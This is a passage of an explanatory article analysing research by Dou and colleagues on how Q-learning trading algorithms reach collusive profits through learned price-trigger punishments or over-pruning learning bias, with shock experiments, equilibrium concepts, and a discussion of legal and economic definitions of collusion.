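An extra unit therefore costs about $0.074 \times 1.9 = 0.14$ in expected punishment, slightly more than the 0.125 it gains. The milder the punishment, the further orders would rise from the cartel's level towards the competitive level.

False alarms cost almost nothing at this setting. Noise crosses the threshold in 0.24% of periods, and about a third of those crossings lead to punishment, so innocent speculators are punished roughly once every 1,300 periods.

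### When such a scheme can work

Dou and colleagues prove that, with everything else held constant, rational speculators cannot sustain caution in this way in equilibrium if the noise trading risk $\sigma_u$ is large, or if the strength of the information-insensitive investors, $\xi$, is small relative to $\theta$, the market maker's weight on pricing errors.

The condition on noise has parallels in work on product markets, including *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007). When noise dominates the price, speculators learn too little from it about each other's orders. With the baseline numbers and $\sigma_u = 100$, the threat of returning to competition permanently after a single suspicious price is too weak, even with the threshold set where it deters most, at about 1.2 standard deviations. The price crosses that threshold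 about once every nine periods even when no one deviates. Since the cautious phase would end soon anyway, losing it costs only about 27, compared with 87 if it would otherwise last forever. Trading an extra unit raises the chance of crossing by 0.0019, so its expected cost is about 0.05, less than half of the 0.125 it gains. Aiming for less restraint reduces the temptation to deviate, but it also reduces the value of the cautious phase, and the deterrent is still too weak.

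The condition on $\xi$ is more specific to financial markets. When information-insensitive investors barely matter, the market maker sets the price close to its best estimate of the asset's value, as in Kyle's model. Speculators then have to trade cautiously just to protect their information rents, which makes their orders hard to distinguish from noise. In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues describe a conflict between the informative prices speculators need to monitor one another and the low price impact they need to keep their rents.

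Less noise doesn't make a deviation easier to detect in such a market, as the earlier example from Kyle's model shows. Two speculators split a lone speculator's order, 500 shares each, and one of them gained by buying 750. The noise had a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, so the extra 250 shares were a quarter of a standard deviation. If the noise shrinks to a thousandth of that, the speculators' orders in Kyle's model shrink in proportion, and the deviation is still a quarter of a standard deviation. A threshold at $\omega = 1$ would catch it 23% of the time and raise false alarms 16% of the time. At $\xi = 500$, by contrast, the information-insensitive investors keep price impact at 0.002 regardless of the noise, so the speculators' orders don't shrink and a deviation is easy to detect once the noise is small.

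### How the algorithms get there

The proposition concerns traders who understand the market and each other. Q-learning algorithms have no such understanding, and they could equally have settled at the non-collusive equilibrium, which also exists in a quiet market. Dou and colleagues explain the outcome by following the Q-values of aggressive and cautious orders as exploration gives way to exploitation. The profits below, calculated for an asset worth 1 above average, help show why those Q-values move as they do.

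| Own order | Rival's order | Own expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 171 | random, 146 on average | 62.6 |
| 125 | random, 146 on average | 57.3 |
| 171 | 171 | 54.1 |
| 125 | 171 | 51.0 |
| 125 | 125 | 62.5 |

When nearly all orders are random, the largest order earns the most, 62.6 compared with 57.3 for the cautious one. The algorithms therefore start the exploitation phase with aggressive orders ranked highest in almost every row.

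Then both algorithms begin to act on that ranking, so each one's aggressive order meets the other's, and profit drops to 54.1. The price also moves strongly with the asset's value, so both start the next period in a state with a strong last price. Occasionally the last price has moved only moderately, but the algorithms submit aggressive orders in that state too, and the next price is strong again. Over many updates, the Q-values of aggressive orders fall in both kinds of state.

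The entries for cautious orders change much less during this time, because the algorithms seldom submit them. An entry formed against random rivals reflects a profit of about 57 per period, and the entry for the aggressive order eventually falls below it. When this happens in a state with a moderate last price, the algorithms switch to the cautious order in that state. If both do, they earn 62.5 and the price again moves only moderately, which brings them back to the same kind of state. As this repeats, the Q-value of the cautious order rises, both because the profit is higher and because the update rule adds the value of the next state.

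An algorithm that turned cautious alone would earn 51.0, less than before, and would soon go back to its old trading, so both tables have to change at about the same time. It probably helps that both algorithms see the same last price and asset values and learn at the same rate. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues call the use of similar algorithms "instrumental, though not necessary" for coordination.

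After a large price move, aggressive orders remain the best choice. An unusually large move therefore leads to aggressive trading in the next period, which works as a punishment even though neither algorithm has a concept of punishment. The punishment can outlast the algorithms' one-period memory, because aggressive orders cause another large price move, which becomes part of the next state.

This explains the start of a punishment better than its end. If every strong price led to fully aggressive orders, and those orders always led to another strong price, trading would never become cautious again. In the simulations, it usually does after two periods. So some rows for strong prices must hold orders cautious enough to bring the price back down.

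Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute, who discussed the work of Dou and colleagues at a workshop on AI in finance, called it "mysterious" that learners with no model of their opponent behave like the traders in trigger-strategy theory. He asked whether one can confidently say they have truly learned the theory's principles. The learners may have learned a connection between last period's price and the most profitable order now, though they certainly haven't worked out that a high price suggests a large order by a rival. An experimenter can test for that connection by moving the price.

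### Shocks to a settled market

After the 1,000 quiet markets behind the average $\Delta$ of 0.75 ($\xi = 500$, $\sigma_u = 0.1$) had settled, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to each in the third period. The order went in the same direction as the speculators' trades, so the speculators got a worse price. Dou and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times in each market to average out chance.

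The four shock sizes are percentages of a speculator's average order. A speculator orders 146 units when the asset's value is 1 away from its average, and the average distance is 0.77, so the average order is about 113 units. The middle columns of the table follow from this figure and the baseline settings. The price steps are those of the grid the algorithms use to record prices when the asset is worth 1 above average.

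| Shock, share of average order | Units | Standard deviations of noise | Price change | Price steps | Speculators' response in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.28 | 2.8 | 0.0006 | 0.1 | none on average |
| 2.5% | 2.8 | 28 | 0.006 | 0.8 | more aggressive orders |
| 11.5% | 13 | 130 | 0.026 | 4 | about the same increase |
| 15% | 17 | 170 | 0.034 | 5 | about the same increase |

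Both speculators traded more aggressively after the three larger shocks, although neither had done anything unusual. The increase was about the same each time, even though the largest shock was six times the size of the 2.5% shock. The response was much weaker in the following period, and trading then returned to normal. This pattern is close to the two-mode behaviour in the theory of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti.

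The response is fairly mild on average. A complete return to competition would raise orders by 14%, from 146 to 167 units. The fitted $\eta$ of 0.327 implies an average rise of about a third of that, or 4.7%. This figure also accounts for two patterns that Dou and colleagues report in the price paths. A 2.5% shock to one order changes the price's distance from average by only 1.25%, because two speculators are trading. The punishment then changes it by 4.7%, so the price is further from normal in the period after the shock than during it. After a 15% shock, the change falls from 7.5% to 4.7%, so the price begins to recover at once.

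An average of 4.7% could come from complete reversions to competition in a third of the cases, as in the theoretical scheme, or equally from mild increases of about two steps on the order grid in every case. Once exploration has ended, an algorithm always submits the same order in the same state, so $\eta$ summarises differences between markets and between states, not a random draw by the algorithms.

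Dou and colleagues plot the simulated responses next to those of the theoretical scheme, and they look very similar. Part of the similarity comes from fitting, because they chose $T$ to match the length of the punishment, $\omega$ to match the average profit, and $\eta$ to match the first response to the largest shock. They did not fit the equal response to shocks of different sizes or the rate at which the punishment fades, so the matches on these two features are stronger evidence.

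The algorithms' lack of response to the smallest shock is weaker evidence. In the theory, speculators see the exact price and choose to tolerate small movements. The algorithms see a price rounded to a grid of 31 points, and a change of 0.0006 is less than a tenth of one step for an asset worth 1 above average. In most cases, their recorded state is the same as it would have been without the shock, so they have nothing to respond to. If the grid is set separately for each value, the steps are finer for assets close to their average value. Over all ten values, the smallest shock should change the recorded price about 20% of the time, and the 2.5% shock almost 90% of the time.

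The grid alone would thus produce most of the difference between the two. Some learned tolerance may account for the rest, since a response in a fifth of the cases should still show up faintly in the average. Dou and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2024 conference version that with a coarser grid the speculators would miss small deviations even without noise. They also report that their results hold on finer grids if the learning settings change accordingly. Repeating the smallest shock on a price grid at least ten times as fine would separate the two explanations, because traders who still ignored it would have learned to do so.

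The increase after larger shocks might also have a less strategic cause. A large shock takes the market to prices it rarely reaches, and the table rows for those prices may hold orders left over from earlier stages of learning. Random leftover orders would average 146 units, about what the speculators submit anyway, so they can't explain a rise of 4.7%. Orders left over from when both algorithms traded aggressively could explain the rise, and also why the size of the shock makes so little difference. These orders would still deter deviations if the algorithms had met them often enough while exploring.

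### A forced deviation

A noise shock shows how the speculators respond to a price. In a second experiment, Dou and colleagues forced one of the two speculators to trade more aggressively for a single period, in the direction that raised its profit. The other speculator earned less in that period. In the next period both traded more aggressively, by the same amount on average, and both earned less than usual because the price moved so far against them.

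The deviating speculator takes part in its own punishment because its algorithm doesn't record its last order. Each algorithm's state contains the last price and two asset values. When the price comes out too high, the speculator that caused it is therefore in the same state as its rival, and its table doesn't distinguish a price it moved from one that someone else moved. The firms in Green and Porter's model also punish together, but they know why they are doing it.

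### Taking the last price away

If the algorithms sustain their caution by reacting to the last price, removing that price from the state should end the caution. Dou and colleagues did this and trained the algorithms again in the quiet market. The punishment pattern did not develop, and $\Delta$ fell to zero.

The strongest evidence for the price-trigger explanation is that the same learning rule, with the same order grid and in the same quiet market, led to competitive profits once the algorithms could no longer condition their orders on the price. If Q-learning generally settled on cautious orders, it would have done so after this change too. A $\Delta$ of 0.75 alone is weaker evidence because it can arise in several ways, including from orders that hardly differ from random ones.

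Removing the last price takes away the algorithms' means of monitoring, but it also shrinks each table from 46,500 entries to 1,500, so the average entry gets 31 times as many random trials. The algorithms therefore learn the value of each order far more thoroughly, which alone might bring them closer to competition. Replacing the last price with a random number from 1 to 31 would remove only the information and keep each table at its original size.

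The reported scope of the result has also narrowed. In the 2024 version, Dou and colleagues wrote that $\Delta$ was roughly zero when the speculators could not see the last price, whatever the level of noise. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the profits in noisy markets, where the speculators ignore the last price even when they can see it. The July 2025 version reports the result only for the quiet market.

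### How close this is to an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no trader can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The theoretical price-trigger scheme meets a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which also requires each trader's behaviour to be its best choice in situations that never arise. Dou and colleagues state that the algorithms' behaviour does not fully meet this standard, but their numerical tests suggest that it is approximately a Nash equilibrium, in that no local deviation is profitable.

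The restriction to local deviations matters because a punishment that is the same for every deviation deters small ones better than large ones. On the fitted numbers, the expected punishment costs a speculator 1.9. A speculator at 146 units that goes up one step on the order grid gains 0.4 when the asset is worth 1 above average and 1.1 at the most extreme value, 1.64 above average, so neither deviation is worth the punishment. Jumping to the largest order on the grid instead gains 1.9 at a value of 1 above average, about equal to the expected punishment, and 5.1 at the most extreme value, which is well above it.

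So a speculator could profit by trading cautiously most of the time and aggressively when the asset is far from its average value, unless its rival responds more harshly than average on those occasions. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) describes the same temptation in cartels of producers, whose members gain most from undercutting each other when demand is high. A rational cartel anticipates this and restrains itself less in booms. The algorithms could in principle learn to do the same, since the current asset value is part of their state and each value has its own rows in the table.

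## Cautious trading produced by biased learning

When the noise trading risk $\sigma_u$ is 100, noise moves the price so much that a price trigger can't keep orders small. Yet Dou and colleagues report that each of the two speculators earns about 54 per period, the same rounded figure as in the quiet market. They attribute the extra profit to over-pruning bias, a learning algorithm's tendency to permanently discard aggressive orders after unlucky losses. They call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger "artificial intelligence".

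### How bad luck removes an order

At a price impact of 0.002, a noise order of one standard deviation moves the price by 0.2. This raises or lowers a speculator's profit by 34 if it buys the largest permitted order, 171 units, and by 25 if it buys the cartel's 125 units. Expected profit is only about 60 when the asset is worth 1 above average, so luck accounts for much of an algorithm's profit in any one period.

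Suppose the rival orders 146 units. The largest order then earns 1.9 more on average than an order of 146 units. Suppose also that the algorithm's table has this difference right. Each time the noise traders buy 100 units, the entry for the largest order falls by 1% of 34, or 0.34. After six such periods in a row, it is below the entry for 146 units, and the algorithm switches to the smaller order. The entry for the largest order then stays low, because the algorithm updates only the entry for the order it submits.

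If chance instead raises the entry by 2, the algorithm keeps submitting the largest order, and each further trade removes 1% of the error on average. The algorithm therefore makes the trades that correct an overestimate but not those that would correct an underestimate.

Small orders can drop out of use in the same way, but larger orders do so more easily, because the entry for 125 units moves by only 0.25 when the entry for 171 units moves by 0.34. Dou and colleagues compare the result to risk aversion, because the algorithm avoids orders with volatile profits although nothing in its programming penalises volatility. Hao Yang, the discussant quoted earlier, finds the same preference for safe choices in other simulated markets, including one of his own in which Q-learning speculators attack a currency less often.

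Random exploration can bring a discarded order back, but slowly. Halving the error in an order's estimated value takes 69 random trials, and an average entry gets roughly 430. By the time the chance of a random order has fallen to 16%, only about 69 of those trials are left, so an order discarded after that will probably stay discarded.

### How accurate the estimates can be

Take a speculator whose rival orders the cartel's 125 units. If it raises its own order by one grid step, from 125 to 128.6 units, its expected profit rises from 62.5 to 63.4, a gain of about 0.9. To find this out, the algorithm has to compare two entries that are both averages of noisy profits. An experience that is $h$ updates old has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^h$ in the average. The squares of these weights add up to $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, so noise traders alone give the entry a standard deviation of

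$$25\times\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}} = 25 \times 0.071 \approx 1.8$$

at the baseline forgetting rate of 0.01. That is twice the gain the algorithm is trying to detect. Even if it kept updating both entries, the better order would have the lower entry about 37% of the time.

With a fixed forgetting rate of 0.01, the algorithm's entry for an order is never more accurate than a plain average of 199 profits, however often it has tried that order. Telling these two orders apart with reasonable confidence would require averaging about 7,000 profits for each.

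Close to the competitive order, the differences are even smaller. If the rival orders 167 units, a speculator who orders 149 units instead of 167 earns only 0.6 less per period. This small loss does little to keep the algorithm at the competitive order, so even a slight bias towards less volatile orders can move it well below that level.

Luck comes from the next asset's value as well as from noise traders. Each update includes the best Q-value in the next state, which is higher when that asset's value lies further from average. On the baseline grid, this luck has a standard deviation of nearly 60 and adds noise of about 4 to every estimate. It also does so in the quiet market, so the algorithms there must often misjudge orders too. But the next asset's value is unrelated to the order just submitted, so this luck gives small orders no advantage.

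When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the algorithms' state, profits in the quiet market settled at the competitive level, even though this second source of luck was still present. Inaccurate estimates apparently don't make the algorithms cautious unless the noise also grows with the size of the order, as it does when it comes from the noise traders.

### An equilibrium with mistaken beliefs

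A speculator who wrongly avoids large orders is not in a Nash equilibrium, because it could gain by changing its strategy. Fershtman and Pakes (2012), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, defined a weaker concept for players who learn from experience. An experience-based equilibrium meets three conditions:

- Play stays within a set of states that keep recurring.
- In each of these states, every player takes the action it values most highly, even if some of its valuations are wrong.
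- A player's valuation of the action it takes matches what that action really earns on average.

The third condition applies only to the actions the players take, so their valuations of actions they no longer try can stay wrong indefinitely. This is similar to the self-confirming equilibrium that Fudenberg and Levine described in 1993.

Dou and colleagues prove that an experience-based equilibrium can sustain orders anywhere from the cartel's level to just below the competitive level, at any noise trading risk $\sigma_u$ and any strength $\xi$ of the information-insensitive investors. The result is weak because it places almost no restrictions on traders' beliefs about orders they haven't tried. It shows that such cautious trading is possible but doesn't predict that learning algorithms will arrive at it. In the quiet market, for example, both a biased equilibrium and a price-trigger equilibrium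 can exist in theory, but the simulated traders settle on price triggers.

Dou and colleagues also applied Fershtman and Pakes's formal test to the settled markets. The noisy markets passed, but so did the quiet ones, because the equilibrium concept behind the test includes Nash equilibria as a special case. The test therefore can't identify the bias.

To get sharper predictions, they study one particular bias, in which a speculator's valuation of aggressiveness $\chi$ is too low by

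$$\frac{\varsigma}{2}\,\chi^2\sigma_u^2$$

where $\varsigma$ measures how strongly the speculator overrates the danger of noise. With two speculators and a fixed price impact, each of them subtracts this penalty from its expected profit and picks the order that looks best, which leads to

$$\chi = \frac{1}{3\lambda + \varsigma\sigma_u^2}$$

If $\varsigma$ is zero, this is the competitive order of 167 units. At $\sigma_u = 100$, a $\varsigma$ of about $8.6\times10^{-8}$ lowers it to 146 units, where the normalised profit $\Delta$ is 0.75. The table shows how such a speculator evaluates the orders when its rival also orders 146 units.

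| Order | True expected profit | Speculator's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| 146 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| 171 | 62.6 | 59.2 |

The valuations include the penalty plus a constant of 9.1. The constant makes the valuation of the submitted order correct, as the third condition requires, and doesn't affect the ranking. The speculator undervalues the largest order by 3.4, and trading 146 units gives it no evidence of this error.

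The formula gives two predictions. The discount factor doesn't appear in it, so patience shouldn't matter. And for a given $\varsigma$, more noise means more caution:

| Noise trading risk $\sigma_u$ | Order | Normalised profit $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 166 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 161 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 146 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 127 | almost 1 |

### Deviations in the noisy market

In the noisy market, Dou and colleagues repeated the two experiments that had shown the price trigger in the quiet market. When they added an unexpected noise order, neither speculator changed its trading afterwards. When they forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period, it earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, the first speculator returned to its usual order and the rival kept trading as before.

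So a speculator could take profit from its rival without any punishment, and yet it does not learn to. That fits biased learning well.

A price trigger that is rarely set off might look much the same, though. The largest of the earlier noise shocks, 17 units, is 0.17 standard deviations of ordinary noise in this market. If the speculators punished price moves beyond 1.2 standard deviations, the shock would raise the chance of a punishment by about 3 percentage points. Average orders in the next period would rise by less than half a percent, too little to see easily on a chart. A sharper test would compare the speculators' orders after naturally large price moves with their orders after small ones.

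### Profits at different noise levels

As the noise level $\sigma_u$ rises from about 0.007 to 148, the average $\Delta$ follows a U shape, falling at first because noise makes prices less useful for monitoring, then rising because noise increases the bias. Dou and colleagues sorted the sessions by how the traders reacted to shocks. Price triggers account for most of the cautious trading up to a $\ln \sigma_u$ of about 1, and biased learning accounts for most of it from about 3. In between, some sessions show one pattern and some the other.

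These logarithms correspond to a $\sigma_u$ of 2.7 and 20 units. At 2.7, a typical noise order is slightly smaller than one step on the speculators' order grid, so a small deviation is becoming hard to spot in the price. At 20, a typical noise order is about half the distance between the cartel's order and the competitor's order. It adds noise of only about 0.35 to the estimates, compared with 1.8 at $\sigma_u = 100$, so the bias should still be weak. This helps explain why profits are lowest between the two extremes.

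The opposite slopes are good evidence for two separate mechanisms, since a single mechanism that only weakened or only strengthened as noise increased would not produce a U-shaped curve. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, still divides the two mechanisms by noise level.

### Patience and randomness

Varying the discount factor $\rho$ is a cleaner test, because a price trigger works only if speculators care about future profits. On the fitted numbers, the expected punishment for a suspicious price costs a speculator 1.9 at the baseline $\rho$ of 0.95, but would cost less than 0.1 at a $\rho$ of 0.05. When Dou and colleagues varied $\rho$ over this range, $\Delta$ rose with $\rho$ in the quiet market but changed little in the noisy one. Fear of punishment therefore can't explain why speculators in the noisy market trade cautiously even when they put almost no weight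 on the future.

This result also confirms that randomness in the next asset's value doesn't cause the caution. That randomness enters the estimates only through the discounted Q-value of the next state, so lowering $\rho$ from 0.95 to 0.05 cuts its weight to a nineteenth. If it mattered much, $\Delta$ would have changed.

A simpler explanation, not yet ruled out, is that the noise leaves the algorithms unable to rank their orders at all, so they settle on more or less random ones. Random orders from this grid have an average $\Delta$ of 0.68, close to the 0.7 that an earlier draft of the paper gives for the noisy market at baseline settings. But in that draft $\Delta$ also reaches 0.8 or 0.9 at higher forgetting rates, more than random orders would earn on average, so at those settings the algorithms do seem to lean towards caution. At baseline settings, their average order would be a better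 way than $\Delta$ to distinguish caution from randomness. Another useful experiment would replace the noise traders with random bonuses and losses that are equally large for every order, which should eliminate over-pruning but not random rankings.

The grid also keeps the speculators from trading so cautiously that their profits fall sharply. With the $\varsigma$ from above, a speculator in a market with $\sigma_u = 250$ would order 88 units without the grid, far below the cartel's 125, and $\Delta$ would drop to about 0.2. In the simulation, the smallest permitted order is 121 units, where $\Delta$ is still 0.99. Dou and colleagues ran a market with this much noise, and each speculator earned about 54.5. It is unclear whether the bias would be as profitable if the algorithms could choose much smaller orders.

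Poor learning can reduce profits in other settings. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), which simulates traders that learn with neural networks, each trader's exploration adds noise to the price and makes it harder for the others to learn. When many traders interact, they earn less than the theoretical benchmark.

### Forgetting and exploration

The calculation of estimation noise predicts that, in a noisy market, the forgetting rate $\alpha$ matters a great deal and the speed $\beta$ at which exploration fades matters little. The earlier draft reports this pattern. The table shows its results for two speculators with the same forgetting rate at $\sigma_u = 100$, alongside the noise that the formula implies for an order of 125 units.

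| Forgetting rate $\alpha$ | Profits that an entry effectively averages | Noise in the entry | Normalised profit $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 5.7 | 0.8 |

At the lowest forgetting rate, the noise is smaller than the 0.9 gained by going one step above the cartel's order, and most of the extra profit disappears. The bias therefore depends on the algorithm's settings as well as on the market. Lowering the forgetting rate reduces the bias but makes training take much longer.

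The starting table may partly explain the low $\Delta$ in the first row. It ranks aggressive orders highest, and at a forgetting rate of 0.001, an entry that receives only its 430 random trials keeps 65% of its starting value. Exploration that fades more slowly would reduce this effect by giving each entry more trials, but in the draft $\Delta$ stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 at the lowest forgetting rate when $\beta$ changed.

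In the quiet market, by contrast, $\Delta$ depends on how the two settings are combined, and is highest when both are high or both are low. In the earlier draft, $\Delta$ is 0.4 or less for 11 of the 16 combinations, so profits from price triggers are less robust to these settings than Dou and colleagues suggest when they describe profits as robust under both mechanisms.

### Does the bias have to be shared?

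In the November 2023 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues called the mechanism "homogenized learning biases", which suggests that all the speculators need the same flaw. In the July 2024 version, they wrote that speculators in noisy markets earn extra profits "provided they use equally naive algorithms". In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, however, Goldstein says that similar algorithms help but aren't necessary under either mechanism.

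The earlier draft tests this by giving the two speculators different forgetting rates in the noisy market. Whenever the rates differ, speculator A has the lower rate and therefore the smaller bias.

| A's forgetting rate | B's forgetting rate | A's $\Delta$ | B's $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

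The two speculators together still earn more than competitors would, even when only one is strongly biased, so Goldstein is right in that sense. But both do well only if both are biased, because otherwise the less biased one takes most of the gain. For example, a $\Delta$ of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B corresponds to orders of about 160 and 149 units, so A trades almost like a competitor and profits from B's restraint.

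This gives each trading firm a reason to improve its own algorithm. In the draft's experiments, a speculator never earned less with the lowest forgetting rate, 0.001, than with a higher one, whichever rate its rival used. If both firms followed that incentive, they would choose 0.001 and end up with a $\Delta$ of 0.2, although they could have had 0.7 or 0.8 by keeping higher rates. Firms therefore face the same dilemma in choosing forgetting rates that speculators face in choosing orders.

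Dou and colleagues also ran algorithms with a second layer that learns which forgetting rate to use, and these algorithms coordinated on high rates. If this result holds up, the speculators can keep their bias even when they are free to reduce it. But engineers who set the rate themselves could test several rates and choose the most profitable one. It isn't obvious what would stop them, though the longer training that lower rates need might.

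### Does a small $\xi$ rule out price triggers?

Dou and colleagues find price triggers at low noise and biased learning at high noise in markets with strong information-insensitive investors. When these investors are weak, they find biased learning at every noise level. This matches their theory, in which weak information-insensitive investors make price triggers impossible however small the noise $\sigma_u$ is. Their evidence comes from markets with $\xi = 5$, where a rival doesn't react to a forced deviation at either $\sigma_u = 0.1$ or $\sigma_u = 100$.

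However, $\xi = 5$ is not small enough to produce such a market. As calculated earlier, the efficient price has a weight of only 0.4% at that value, and price impact is about 0.2. The main change from $\xi = 500$ is that noise is a hundred times larger relative to the speculators' orders.

If $\sigma_u$ and $\xi$ are both divided by 100, Q-values shrink in the same proportion, so the ranking of orders stays the same, and the order and price grids adjust automatically. Apart from the effect of the 0.4% weight, the algorithms' choices therefore depend only on the ratio $\sigma_u/\xi$, so the experiments with $\xi = 5$ can be placed on the U-shaped curve for $\xi = 500$.

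| $\xi$ | $\sigma_u$ | Equivalent $\sigma_u$ at $\xi = 500$ | Natural logarithm of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 200 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 10,000 | 9.2 |

The supposedly quiet market with $\xi = 5$ falls in the range where biased learning is already replacing price triggers, which is enough to explain the absence of a reaction there.

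This rescaling is calculated from the published formulas. Dou and colleagues don't report it, but some of their figures support it. At $\xi = 5$ and $\sigma_u = 2$, they report a profit of about 0.54 per speculator, a hundredth of the usual 54. They also state that the U shape is highly robust across levels of $\xi$. If a small $\xi$ ruled out price triggers at every noise level, the left side of the U should disappear, because biased learning weakens as noise falls.

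The reported source of the speculators' profit doesn't fit the pricing rule. Dou and colleagues say that in this market the speculators' combined profit of 1.08 comes from the noise traders and that the information-insensitive investors play a negligible part. But noise traders lose $\lambda\sigma_u^2 = 0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ on average, so about a quarter of the profit must come from someone else. The market maker breaks even, so that quarter must come from the information-insensitive investors. At $\xi = 5$ and a price impact of 0.2, they sell one unit for every unit that others buy, so they take the other side of practically every trade.

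A run at $\xi = 5$ and $\sigma_u = 0.001$ would test the calculation. If the ratio is what matters, price triggers should appear with a $\Delta$ of about 0.75, as in the quiet baseline market, but no price triggers should appear if Dou and colleagues are right about $\xi$.

The theoretical claim may still be correct for markets close to Kyle's model, but at $\theta = 0.1$ a market is that close only if $\xi$ is well below 0.32. Dou and colleagues would have to repeat the deviation experiments in such a market, with very little noise, to show whether the market maker's attention to the asset's value is enough to prevent price triggers.

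## Does cautious trading without an agreement count as collusion?

The two speculators earn about as much in the quiet market, where they react to price moves, as in the noisy market, where neither reacts to the other. Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion. A lawyer would probably call neither collusion, and many economists would use the word only for the quiet market. This disagreement is about what the word means, so more simulations can't settle it.

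### Four definitions

- Under the agreement definition, traders collude if two or more of them have agreed to restrain competition.
- Under the punishment definition, traders collude if they earn more than competitors would and keep it that way by punishing anyone who breaks ranks.
- Under the behavioural definition, traders collude if together they earn more than in the non-collusive equilibrium, and if each could gain in the short run by deviating, at a cost to the others.
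- Under the profit definition, traders collude if they earn more than in the non-collusive equilibrium, so that the normalised profit $\Delta$ is above zero.

The agreement definition comes from US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require an agreement between at least two parties. Securities trading has its own laws, but Dou and colleagues note that section 1 also applies to collusion that suppresses competition in financial markets. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) argued that programs which choose pricing rules without human intervention don't violate section 1 when they collude. He was clearly using "collude" in a wider sense than the agreement definition allows.

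That wider sense is usually the punishment definition, which Calvano and co-authors used in their 2020 experiments with price-setting algorithms. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises their finding that Q-learning sellers learned, without communicating, to charge more than competing sellers would and sustained those prices by punishing deviations.

Dou and colleagues adopt the behavioural definition, which they say concerns what agents do, whereas legal definitions emphasise intent. They concede that biased learning "may not count as collusion" in the terminology of Calvano and co-authors.

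### Five cases

| Case | Agreement | Punishment | Behavioural | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two algorithms with a learnt price trigger | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two algorithms with over-pruning bias | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two human traders who hold back because they dislike risk | No | No | Yes in money, no in their own terms | Yes |
| One informed trader alone | No | No | No | Depends on the benchmark |
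| Two firms that run the same vendor's model | Only if the firms agreed | Only if the model punishes | Yes, if it trades less than competitors would | Same as behavioural |

The agreement definition oddly counts two traders as colluding if they agree to hold back but cheat on each other from the first day, even though prices are as informative as ever. It doesn't count two algorithms that hold back for a million periods without an agreement.

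The profit definition is hard to apply to a lone trader. With one speculator, the non-collusive equilibrium and the perfect cartel are the same, so $\Delta$ is zero divided by zero. Using two competitors as the benchmark instead would make the lone trader's profit look collusive, even though it has no one to collude with. At the baseline price impact of 0.002, and with the asset worth 1 above average, it buys 250 units and earns 125, while two competitors earn 111 between them. The profit definition also counts traders as colluding when they have no choice. If an exchange capped each speculator's order at 125 units, two speculators would earn exactly the cartel's profit by obeying the rule.

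The behavioural definition excludes the capped traders, who can't deviate, and the lone trader, who has no profitable deviation, but its second condition excludes little else in this market. When a rival orders $x$ units, the most profitable reply is $250 - x/2$, which is larger than $x$ whenever $x$ is below the competitive 167 units. If two speculators both order less than that, each can always gain by ordering more, and the larger order always costs the rival money. For two uncapped traders who submit equal orders, the second condition therefore holds whenever the first does. Even algorithms that had learned nothing and ordered at random from the permitted grid would count as colluding, since their average $\Delta$ is well above zero.

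Now take the two human traders. Suppose each knows the right expected profit for every order but subtracts $a/2$ times the variance of that profit, a standard way to model dislike of risk. The noise traders give an order of $x$ units a profit variance of $\lambda^2\sigma_u^2x^2$, so each trader's best order is

$$x = \frac{v-\bar v}{3\lambda + a\lambda^2\sigma_u^2}$$

This is the formula for two speculators with over-pruning bias, except that $a\lambda^2$ replaces $\varsigma$, the strength of the bias. At a noise trading risk of 100, an $a$ of about 0.02 leads both humans to order 146 units, which gives a $\Delta$ of 0.75. Nobody could distinguish these humans from the biased algorithms by their orders, prices or profits.

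Biased algorithms and cautious humans would respond differently to accurate information. The largest permitted order, 171 units, would earn either kind of trader 1.9 more on average. A biased algorithm wrongly estimates that it would not, and would switch to that order if its estimates were accurate. The humans know they could earn the extra 1.9 but decline because they consider the added risk as bad as losing 3.4. Whether the behavioural definition covers the humans depends on whether "gain" means money or whatever the trader cares about. If it means money, the definition counts ordinary prudence as collusion.

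The vendor case is hard for the punishment definition because it could produce as perfect a cartel as the market allows without any punishment. If a vendor trained one model to maximise its clients' joint profit, the model could order 125 units for each firm whatever the last price was, so it would never punish a deviation. Each firm would earn the cartel's profit, even though it could gain by overriding the model for a single period.

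In their March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues compare the use of similar underlying models to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which a common supplier coordinates its customers. They add that the practice may be "deliberate or incidental". Whether it counts as collusion under the agreement definition depends on which it is. Incidental sharing can still matter economically, particularly in the noisy market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that agents running the same model may make the same errors. Both speculators profit from over-pruning bias only if both have it, and a shared model would give it to both.

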